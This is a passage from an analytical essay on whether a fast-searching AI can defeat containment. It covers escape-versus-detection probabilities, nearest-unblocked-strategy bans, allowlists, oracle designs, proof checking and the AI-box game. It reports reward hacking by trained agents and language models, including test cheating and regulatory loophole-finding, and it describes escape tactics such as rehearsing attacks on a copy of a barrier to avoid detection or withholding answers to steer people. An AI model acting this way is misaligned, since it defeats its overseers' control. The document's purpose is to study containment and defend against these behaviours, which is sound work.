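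Failure may also end the search. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and q the chance that a failed try leads people to step in and stop the system. If the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001). If failures carry no risk of being stopped, the chance that at least one of 5,000 tries succeeds is more than 99%. If each failure carries a one-in-ten risk of being stopped, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1%, however fast the system can think.

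The risk that a failed try will be detected is one of the better reasons to doubt that speed alone defeats a barrier, but it depends on people noticing failures and acting on them. A failed try that looks like an ordinary software error may have no consequences for the system. The system may also learn from its failures, making later tries more likely to succeed. If a developer runs ten thousand copies of a system and each fails once, the developer has ten thousand failures to investigate. A system that understands these risks has good reason to do as much of its searching as possible in a model of the barrier, and to try the real one only when it is fairly sure of success.

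### Limits on what any model can predict

Some limits on prediction apply to any system, however intelligent. A process is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only ten more days. Once measurement error limits the forecast, more computing does not help. This is why detailed weather forecasts lose most of their value somewhere beyond ten days. Individual neurons can also behave chaotically, so it may be impossible to predict exactly what a particular guard will say days in advance.

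Other processes are predictable in principle, but predicting them exactly would take far too much computation. For example, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. To describe all 28 at once with the equations of quantum mechanics, using only ten points for each dimension of space, a computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, which often work very well but bring back the errors that mislead a search.

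Sometimes the information is not available. If the father's passcode is the number of a locker he had at school, the daughter can't deduce it from his habits, however long she thinks.

Intelligence does not make a system all-knowing, but a search can look for plans that do not depend on anything unpredictable. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but only needs to keep it within reach of the flippers. Similarly, a persuasive prisoner who has a useful answer to most of a guard's possible replies does not need to know the exact reply in advance. So limits on prediction do not show, as some people conclude, that even a superintelligent system would be much less able to outwit its guards than the prisoner story suggests.

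This kind of steering depends on repeated feedback. Vinge's prisoner can correct a mistake in the next message, but would have to get everything right in advance if allowed only one. Chaos therefore protects people much better when the system has few chances to see how they react.

### Barriers a system can study in advance

The argument from chaos is weakest for barriers made of software. Engineers design digital computers so that the same program, starting from the same state with the same input, gives the same result. A copy of the program is therefore a nearly perfect model of the original. A search can test the copy as fast as the computer allows, and failed attempts on the copy do not alert anyone guarding the original.

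Much of the software that engineers use to isolate programs is public, including whole operating systems. Language models are trained on its source code, its manuals and reports of its past flaws, so a system may already know a good deal about a barrier before it is placed inside. The attack on HAWK likewise came from reading published work and testing ideas by calculation. A contained system that can run programs may be able to do the same with parts of its own barrier. If it can only reason about the code, it has to predict what the code would do, and errors in its predictions will mislead it in the ways described above.

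Designers could respond by keeping the barrier's design secret. Cryptographers have distrusted this approach since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A key is easy to replace after a leak, but replacing a whole design may take years. Secrecy also keeps out honest experts who might have found the flaws first.

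A secret design is also easier to guess than a random key. Its designers probably used familiar programming languages, public components and common habits, and a model that has read a great deal of software can make good guesses about all three. That reading does not help it guess a 128-bit random key. Designers cannot count on a design staying secret either, because the next system may learn it from any document about it that reaches the training data.

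Even so, keeping some details secret is useful. The system may know the software perfectly and still not know which version is running, how the engineers configured it, or which actions set off an alarm. It can't work these out by thinking harder, so it has to probe the real barrier. This protects designers as long as the details stay secret and people watch for probes.

Such details can also contain their own flaws, which neither the system nor the designers could find by testing a public copy. The daughter can read the router's manual online, but she has to try the factory password to learn that her parents never changed it.

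## Why a list of prohibitions leaves gaps

A blocklist permits everything it leaves out, so a system can get around it without finding a flaw in it. Suppose parents ban their daughter from using her laptop after ten at night. She watches her series on her phone instead, and when they ban the phone, she gets out the old tablet. AI alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. When designers forbid the option a system ranks highest, it takes the next best, which is often very similar to the forbidden one.

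Let A be the option space, F the set of forbidden options and s(a) the score that the system gives to option a. The system then chooses

a* = argmax s(a), taken over every a in A that is not in F

where "argmax" means the option with the highest score. Here are five things the daughter might do after ten, with her own score for each and the sleep it would cost her:

| Option | Her score | Sleep lost |
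|---|---|---|
| Watch on the laptop | 10 | 2 hours |
| Watch on the phone | 9 | 2 hours |
| Watch on the old tablet | 8 | 2 hours |
| Read a novel | 6 | 30 minutes |
| Go to sleep | 3 | None |

With no bans, she chooses the laptop. After the first ban she chooses the phone, and after the second, the tablet. The two bans lower her score from 10 to 8, but she still loses two hours of sleep. The top options are similar because the laptop scores well for showing the series, and anything else that shows it will score well too.

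A penalty works in much the same way as a ban. Taking two points off the laptop's score puts the phone first, just as banning the laptop would, and taking off a hundred points has no further effect.

If each ban covers one option, the parents need a ban for every unacceptable option that scores above the best acceptable one, which here means three bans. A single ban on all screens would achieve the same result. They could also make an acceptable option more attractive, for example by offering to watch two episodes with her on Saturday if she goes straight to sleep. If that raises the score for sleep to 11, they need no bans.

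The number of bans a designer needs depends on how common unacceptable options are near the top of the ranking. Suppose each option there has a chance f of being unacceptable, independently of the others. A designer who bans unacceptable options one at a time then needs f / (1 − f) bans on average before an acceptable option comes first. That is one ban if half the options are unacceptable, and 99 if 99% are. Real options come in families, like the three screens, so one well-chosen ban can rule out many options at once.

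A faster search makes this worse if most of the high-scoring options it adds are unacceptable. That seems likely when designers already know the good ways to do a task and most of the undiscovered ways are cheats. If the search also finds better acceptable options, the designers may not need more bans.

### Russell's loophole principle

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot may disable its off-switch, since it cannot fetch coffee if somebody turns it off. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell replied that the robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas.

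Stuart Russell's loophole principle is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so, or from doing "something effectively equivalent". He compared writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have been failing to do for thousands of years.

The word "sufficiently" makes the principle hard to test, because whenever a prohibition holds, one can say that the machine was not intelligent enough. The tax comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because governments raise enormous sums through tax laws full of loopholes. Many loopholes cost more to use than they save, and legislators close some of the others. But rules with gaps, which work well enough for tax, may be useless where a single breach would be a disaster.

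Russell's principle is about written prohibitions. A taxpayer who finds a gap in the wording of a tax law needs a court to accept it, whereas switching off a router blocks internet access however the parents worded their rule. The distinction is less clear for software barriers, because a permission check that rejects a list of named commands still relies on a list of prohibitions. It blocks every command on the list and lets through any command the list omits.

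People also move to the nearest unblocked strategy, even without searching their options at high speed. *Can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of American limits on exports of AI chips. The 2022 rules limited how fast an exported chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under the limit. The government tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, and a new licensing scheme followed in 2025. When the government extended its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a listed firm, shell companies appeared in which a listed firm owned 49.9%.

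Each round of the chip dispute took a year or more, partly because somebody had to design and manufacture a new product. A system that only has to write a new plan can respond to a new rule in minutes.

### What an allowlist costs

The difference between a blocklist and an allowlist matters most for options nobody has thought of, because only the allowlist forbids them. A faster search can find many more such options, but the allowlist will still forbid any that don't fall within something it already permits.

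AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, worked under an allowlist of this kind. As Russell points out, it could only place stones on empty points of the board. It could not play two stones at once or tamper with its opponent's clock, however long it searched.

A tighter allowlist would have stopped the same program from playing a move that people now study. The move, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, was so odd that Go players thought its operator had made a mistake. David Silver, who led the project, explains in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth line and won. An allowlist of only the moves that good players approved of would have excluded it.

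Allowlists for computer programs have a similar drawback. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve each one before it runs. A safe program never performs a forbidden operation, never reveals a secret and eventually answers every request. A program could follow these rules at first and break them later, so the gatekeeper has to consider everything the program might ever do. A gatekeeper that uses a finite set of rules and never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. The loss may be small in practice if the assistant can rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to check.

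An allowlist can also permit more than its writers intended. For example, "books or sleep" allows the daughter to read an e-book on the tablet, where she can also watch her series. Each entry has to be narrow enough to exclude such cases, but narrower entries also limit what the system can do.

#### When permitted steps combine

Even narrow permissions can combine to allow something forbidden. Suppose the daughter's parents also let her fetch a glass of water and say goodnight to her older brother, who may watch television until midnight. She fetches her water, sits down next to him to say goodnight, and sees the whole episode. Similarly, a program allowed to read customer records and send email can email those records to anyone.

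Designers can forbid particular combinations of actions, but there are many to check. An allowlist of 100 actions contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five, ignoring the order of the steps. The designers are again trying to list what to forbid when there are too many options to list. They can reduce the problem by dividing the permissions among separate programs, so that the one that reads records has no access to email. This works only if the programs cannot pass the records to one another.

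The LessWrong post also recommends allowlists in law, in the form of licensing schemes, because "creative compliance requires the freedom to be creative." The drawback is that these schemes also stop people from doing harmless things that the licensing authority has not considered.

### What trained systems did after a fix

Researchers who train systems by trial and error often work much like a designer who builds a system to maximise a fixed score and then adds bans one at a time. Some of them have described the results. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, which draw on the work of more than 100 researchers. Many concern reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend.

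In 2020, researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. The play area had no edges, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it. The hiders stopped running away, and for a while both teams learned the tactics the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways and using ramps to climb over walls.

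With more training, the agents began to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelters, and hiders pushed ramps out of the play area through its walls. The first fix did stop the agents from running away. The later exploits were not similar to running away, and they depended on errors that had been in the physics engine from the start. So the case is good evidence that designers fail to list every behaviour they need to prohibit, but weaker evidence that banning one behaviour pushes a search to the nearest alternative.

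The StarCraft case looks like a closer match. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, so the agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. Dharna and colleagues write that after the researchers fixed this, the agents learned to walk out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle fairly well for them.

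These events may not have happened in this order. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls the agents leaving the area in the first experiments, which did not use the extra rewards for damage. The two exploits may therefore have come from different set-ups, rather than one emerging in response to a fix for the other. The researchers dealt with the agents leaving the area by changing what happened at the boundary.

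The researchers removed the restriction themselves in the case of the walking robot, though people sometimes describe it as an escape too. Trials of simulated walkers normally end when the robot's body drops below a certain height. The researchers removed this limit because they wanted to see as many ways of moving as possible. They had assumed that a robot could not travel with its feet off the ground almost all the time, but the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips. The height limit had ruled out this way of moving without anyone having to think of it.

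In work published in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design a physical circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. They deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing in such circuits. The best circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but it had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Its output was unsteady, but looked steady over the two thousandths of a second that the scoring system measured.

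The researchers had removed the ordinary way to make a signal by leaving out the capacitors, but they had not counted the room among the system's options. Any list of restrictions on a physical system faces this serious difficulty, because the system's surroundings contain things that nobody would think to list.

#### A better search in the same game

The most direct evidence about search comes from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. In 2024, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and guided it with a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but usually without leaving the first level. It had learned to eat something that made its character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters kept changing their appearance, and the game recorded a success when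 one looked like the Oracle.

Earlier agents had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. The researchers suspect that better guidance led their agent to rarer parts of the game. A restriction that has held against one search may therefore fail against a better one, even if nothing else has changed. But the improvement here came from guidance, and it is unclear whether more speed alone would have led the earlier agents to the same trick.

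#### Gaps that one fix closed

Several of the other accounts end after a single fix:

| System | What it did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot claw, judged by people watching a screen | Placed itself so that it only appeared to hold the object | Added visual cues to depth |
| Pokémon player, rewarded for seeing new things | Stood watching animated water and flowers | Raised the threshold for what counted as new |
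| Language model writing programming puzzles | Described simple puzzles as needing many skills, which a second model believed | Showed the second model only the code |
| Controller for a fusion reactor | Steadied the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, straining the machine | Took those coils out of its control |

The researchers made all four fixes by giving the judge better information, changing what earned a reward or reducing what the system could reach, rather than by adding another forbidden behaviour to a list. The change to the reactor is the most secure of the four, because the controller cannot use coils it has no means of operating.

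The other remedy is to make the acceptable option more attractive, as happened with a Minecraft agent. The agent learned to trigger the reward for crafting an item without making one, so it never got the tools it needed to go further. A version first trained on the opening minutes of human games did not do this. The researchers think this was because it could already make real tools, which led to larger rewards later.

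We can't estimate from these stories how often restrictions fail. Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and nobody has counted the training runs in which a system simply did its task. The cases that ended after one fix are also less reassuring than they look, since researchers usually stop looking for exploits once the system does what they want. The value of f in f / (1 − f) is high in some stories and low in others, but we can't calculate its average from them.

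### How often language models cheat

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models took illegitimate shortcuts on tasks in which they could use software tools. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Several models had low rates above zero, such as 0.9% for GPT-4o. Some models tried to change the constraints on a task, especially in its harder versions.

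The more capable models did not always cheat more. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks without a single exploit, and GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5%. A model's ability to find shortcuts is evidently different from its tendency to take them, which matters for premise 5. But all these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

A low rate of cheating can still add up over many tasks. If a model has a 0.9% chance of cheating on each task and the tasks are independent, it has about a 60% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. This matters if one failure is enough to do harm.

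*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the behaviour in nearly every model tested. The models had to solve difficult programming problems, and Gui had made sure the answers were nowhere in the environment. Many looked for an answer anyway, and some turned to more specialised methods when simpler ones failed. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. This is compatible with the low rates above, because a model counts even if it tried on only a few tasks.

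The models in Gui's test tried another approach when one was blocked, as the argument predicts, but they could not find answers that were not there. Removing what a system is looking for can therefore work where banning particular ways of looking would not. Gui regards the behaviour as a habit that models learned in training environments where answers did leak, and sees no sign of intelligence in it. If so, better training environments might prevent much of it.

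### Loopholes in law

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a setup very close to the daughter's table. They built 72 simulated systems of rules on subjects such as finance, health care and immigration. They based 32 of these on real regulations in which people had found loopholes, and removed the amendments that later closed them. A language model proposed plans, and a simulator scored the results. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and any later plan that broke the rule earned nothing.

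Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but over a training run it rediscovered 61.25% of those that the real amendments had closed. It also found some that existing law had not closed. In the rules on drug patents, it first found loopholes that reforms addressed in 2003 and 2013, then others addressed by proposals that Congress had still not enacted in 2026.

In five of the systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, and its later plans often reused an earlier method while complying with the wording of the new rule. This is an experimental example of the nearest unblocked strategy. But the highest scores mostly came early, and many of the later plans scored poorly. The added rules seem to have made cheating less rewarding without stopping it, just as the daughter's score fell from 10 to 8.

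When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still rediscovered most of the historical ones. That makes sense if a larger penalty affects only the plans that incur it, leaving the model free to find others. When asked, the model identified only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative.

The 61.25% probably overstates how much the model discovered. Many of these loopholes are famous, and the model may well have encountered them before the study's training began. Sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model, without any new rules, found 53.75%. On rule systems set in invented worlds, where memory should help less, the untrained model did better than the trained one (60.6% against 52.1%). So the study is good evidence that language models can find loopholes, but weaker evidence that long training makes them much better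 at it. The simulator and the judge were also language models, and a plan that works in a simulation might fail with a real regulator.

Schneier argued in 2021 that ambiguity would protect most real institutions for some time, because an AI could exploit only rules that people had put into a form a computer could use. Liu and colleagues gave their model the regulations in ordinary English, so this protection has already weakened. Schneier also expected AI to help defenders in the long run, because legislators and programmers could use it to find and close gaps before a rule or program takes effect. But they would still have to fix the many rules already in force, and he doubted that tax authorities could cope with thousands of new loopholes at once.

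An older legal answer to loopholes is to forbid anything that defeats a rule's purpose. A court can then look past the form of a transaction to its substance. Katz and Sandroni, in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It*, argue that such anti-evasion rules can only partly succeed. These rules also make it harder for honest people to know in advance what is allowed. Courts may also take weeks to decide a case that a fast system created in minutes.

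The parents could tell their daughter not to do anything after ten that would leave her tired at school. This one rule covers the tablet, the friend's house and her brother's television, but somebody has to judge each case. For an AI system, the judge is often another model, and a search can also look for cases the judge gets wrong. In 2024, researchers used an automated search to find prompts that made a language model give unsafe answers, with a second model scoring the results. The search filled its collection with prompts whose answers were safe but which the scoring model rated unsafe. The researchers replaced the scoring model with a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

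## Isolation and narrow output channels

Suppose the parents send their daughter to her grandmother's cabin for a week. The cabin has no internet or phone signal. Like switching off the router, this rules out every plan that needs a connection where she is staying. But she might have downloaded six episodes before she left, or she might talk her grandmother into driving her to a café in town.

Engineers can isolate an AI system by removing the routes between it and the outside world. They can run it on a computer with no network connection (an air gap) or withhold tools, such as the ability to run programs or send email. The narrowest arrangement leaves a single output channel, through which the system answers questions. These measures work only if the routes are actually closed, and in several tests in 2026 engineers had left one open by mistake.

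A system that only answers questions can still do harm. Vinge's prisoner gets out by giving advice, and the daughter gets to town by talking. So its designers have to consider how much it can say and what people will do when they hear it.

### Counting the possible answers

One yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A system that can send k bits can send at most 2ᵏ different messages. If those messages are its only influence on the world, it can select among at most 2ᵏ outcomes, however fast it computes. If all those outcomes are acceptable, premise 4 fails, because the search cannot select a harmful one.

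The difficulty lies in checking every outcome:

| What the system may send | Possible messages | Time to review them all at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes-or-no answer | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 5 yes-or-no answers | 32 | 32 seconds |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 40 yes-or-no answers | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 1,000 tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

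A designer can think through what would follow from each of 32 possible messages, but nobody can do that for the 1.1 trillion possible sequences of forty yes-or-no answers, let alone for every possible page of text. The number of possible sequences stays the same if people choose each question after hearing the previous answer.

Designers who cannot review every message can still use the count if they know that very few messages are harmful. Let q be the chance that a message picked at random would lead to a disaster. If the system picks the message, the chance of disaster is at most

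2ᵏ × q

If a random k-bit message has probability q of causing a disaster, then a message chosen by the system has probability at most 2ᵏq. This limit holds even if the system knows which message would do the most damage, because the chance for the worst message can't be larger than the chances for all 2ᵏ messages added together. If q is one in a billion, a five-bit message has at most a 32-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, and a 20-bit message has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance. At 30 bits the limit passes 100% and is useless. q is also hard to know, because nobody has statistics on how often random messages cause disasters.

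Everything people can observe about an answer is part of the message. Suppose the daughter is sulking in her room and will answer only by knocking on the wall, once for yes and twice for no. If she sometimes refuses to answer, each question has three possible results, and forty questions have about 12 quintillion possible sequences of results. Her father also learns something from how long she takes. If he could tell a thousand different delays apart, the timing of each answer could carry about ten bits on top of the answer itself. Designers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but they can only block the channels they have noticed. The laboratory circuit that became a radio receiver had a connection to its surroundings that its builders hadn't accounted for.

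The number of bits an AI system can output doesn't measure how much damage one answer can do. If people ask the system whether a drug is safe and give the drug to millions of patients after a "yes", one wrong bit can kill many of them. A yes-or-no channel is safe only if people can accept the harm from a wrong answer, whether it is "yes" or "no".

### Question-answering designs

An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with so limited a system. It might pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail the people who consult it, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) added that people might become dependent on it. He still judged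 oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and saw many further precautions to add.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two oracles for the worst case. They assumed a box with no flaws and an oracle of unlimited intelligence that values escape above everything else. They also assumed that at least one possible answer would eventually get the oracle released. An oracle that can say anything will give that answer. The designers must therefore either make the answer unavailable or remove the oracle's reason to give it.

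A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. The list might be "yes" and "no", or the names of 32 companies whose shares might do best next week. For more general questions, designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, so a careful designer would have to set the limit very low.

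Safe answers, like permitted steps, can become dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but there are 1,024 ways to combine them, and nobody has approved the combinations. If both oracles had the goal of escaping, each could supply half of a dangerous message.

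A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its objective includes what happens after the current one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want an oracle's only objective to be the reward for its next answer. They also want people to verify each partial answer and settle its reward before asking for the next.

#### Predictions that come true because people read them

An oracle can also make its own answers come true. If it names a company and investors rush to buy the shares, the price will rise even if the company was a bad choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by answering as if nobody will read its answer. Usually the oracle gets no reward and shuts down as soon as it has answered, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic mechanism hides the answer from everyone, compares it with what happens, and rewards the oracle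 for accuracy.

Let F be the quantity that people ask about and o the oracle's answer. A suitable reward in the hidden cases is

−(F − o)²

The oracle's average reward is highest when its answer, o, equals the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets no reward when someone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 7.8 instead. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for cases where nobody saw the prediction, so its public predictions were wrong. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions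 would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that figure would make the profit 10.5.

Predictions of this kind are well suited to warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want to prevent what the answers predict. The paper describes a variant in which the hidden cases occur only in the system's own planning, so people need not hide any real answers. In the original design, the answers can be no better than the tests people run in the hidden cases. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people would have to try it even when they never saw the oracle's answer.

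The low-bandwidth oracle cannot send a dangerous message that is not on its list, whatever its goal. The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it is safe only if it pursues the reward its designers chose. A system trained by trial and error may have learned a different goal, in which case occasionally hiding its answers would not remove its reason to manipulate people.

Neither design restrains the people who ask the questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that an oracle is a powerful resource for whoever has access to it, and that building one would be evidence that others could exist. Some of those might have much wider output channels.

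### Answers that people can check

Counting bits overstates the risk when people can check an answer before they use it. The two prime factors of RSA-896 take up about 896 bits, enough for 2⁸⁹⁶ different messages. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so only one answer passes the check, and the system can only give it or fail to give it. The system's freedom depends on how many outputs would pass the check, which can be very few even when the output is long.

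Mathematical proofs have a similar advantage because they are usually much easier to check than to find. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, on the grounds that a system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood" no matter how intelligent it becomes.

People can check a proof without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

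A theorem can have many proofs, however, and a hostile system could choose among them to influence whoever reads the one it supplies. The LessWrong post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* therefore keeps the proof inside the box. A program checks it, outputs a single bit (correct or not) and deletes it. Mathematicians then lose the ideas in the proof, which are often what they want most.

The post also describes a way to get a complete design from a boxed system without letting the system choose the design. People ask whether any design shorter than a given length meets their specification, and they vary the length until they know how long the shortest one is. They then ask whether a design of that length begins with a 0, and continue one bit at a time. A 10,000-bit design takes about 10,000 questions. Each question has a mathematically determined answer, so the system can only answer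 correctly or fail. The resulting design may still be bad if the specification leaves out something important, but the system will not have chosen it for being bad.

Some of those questions require a proof that no such design exists, which can be extremely long. Interactive proofs avoid the need to read the whole proof by having a weak checker question a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose the daughter says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, and her father can't. He tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If she is bluffing, her chance of getting twenty right in a row is about one in a million. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. It is less clear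 how much extra work the prover would have to do.

#### What checking leaves open

The system can still choose to fail. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano imagined a genie that hates humanity and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The genie can withhold any answer it expects to help people. A system that proves some theorems and pretends to be stuck on others could steer people towards the plan it prefers. Forty true theorems allow about 1.1 trillion patterns of success and failure, as many as forty yes-or-no answers allow. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* treats this as a possibly fatal problem. It suggests that people commit in advance to which questions they will ask after each result, and count a late answer as a failure.

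The check itself may also have gaps. Before the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions for such a case:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the checker?

Making sure that a formal statement means what people intend is hardest outside mathematics. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give as their central caveat that the checker guarantees only the formal statement. The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and many mathematicians have examined it. A formal statement that a new drug is safe would have to describe the human body, and nobody can write one.

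### Whether a safe system can be useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this approach gives up either safety or usefulness. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete. But developers want the AI to cure cancer and invent new technology, so they have to let its ideas out.

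Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. For it to produce inventions that no human could have produced alone, Alice will almost certainly have to carry out steps she does not fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking such an invention to examining an alien machine whose makers have a strong motive to trick you. They conclude that once people let an AI affect the world in order to use it, "you lose the safety in the process".

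#### The AI-box role-play

People often mistake this for a claim about persuasion, partly because of a game that Yudkowsky first played in 2002. One player plays an AI and the other a gatekeeper who decides whether to release it, and they talk by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI, promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 or $20 if he failed, and persuaded the first two gatekeepers to let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. Other people have since played it, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in.

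Yudkowsky has never revealed what he said, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games with people who had agreed to play are far too few to estimate how often persuasion works, but they are a reason to doubt that a determined person can always keep saying no. If a human player can sometimes win, a more capable system would presumably win more often.

The games have little to do with narrow channels, because the AI player can type whatever he likes for two hours. The rules that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards also require the gatekeeper to keep talking, and they let the AI player decide the result of any test the gatekeeper claims to run, so the gatekeeper can't check anything independently. Under these rules, the AI player does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a dangerous blueprint, yet this is how Alice would go wrong, without having to agree to release anything.

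#### What Alice can check

The recipient of an AI system's output is much better off when she can check it. The factors of a large number, for example, are useful and can be checked, and the system can't choose what they are. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far if they mean that every useful output makes people less safe. Other exceptions are proofs of theorems that people choose and programs that come with a proof that they meet an exact specification.

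But the exceptions exclude most of what developers hope for. Alice could test a new drug on cells, then animals, then patients. Each test would cover only the effects she thought to look for, over the time she was willing to wait, just as a blocklist covers only what its designer thought of. If the AI that invented the drug wanted to do harm, it would have every reason to look for harms her tests would miss.

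A correct answer can also be harmful, as when someone asks for the factors of another person's key. Checking answers protects people from a system that chooses its outputs badly, but not from a person who asks for something harmful.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the debate is out of date. They recall sceptics telling them fifteen years ago that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Companies now connect their systems to the internet, let them run programs and give them access to people's email, because a system with more access earns more money.

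### Isolation in working systems

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expected developers to resist strong isolation. They mainly considered an advanced AI being tested in a laboratory, and saw containment as a way to study it until researchers had something better. They asked designers to estimate what the system might be able to do, balance security against convenience, and combine existing isolation tools. Designers should also keep sensitive information away from the system, prepare the people who deal with it, install tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble, and make sure that no single failure would defeat the containment.

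An air gap may not be enough to contain an AI system. A system cut off from the network could still falsify the results of its own tests, interfere with its monitoring software or alter the hardware it runs on. If it falsifies the results, researchers who rely on them to decide whether the system is safe could release it themselves.

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest burdens, for example by preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment must contain a superintelligent system, and might permit only a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them. They predicted that developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They also worried that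 researchers would disable an essential safeguard to get around an awkward restriction.

Researchers once had some hope of keeping an AI ignorant, since they control everything it learns from, and of limiting its contact to a few carefully chosen people. Developers have since given up both advantages by training language models on enormous amounts of public text and selling access to anyone.

#### What Anthropic isolates

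Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three products with different degrees of isolation:

| Product | Where Claude's programs run | What they can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer, inside a sandbox | Files to read, one working folder to change, no network |
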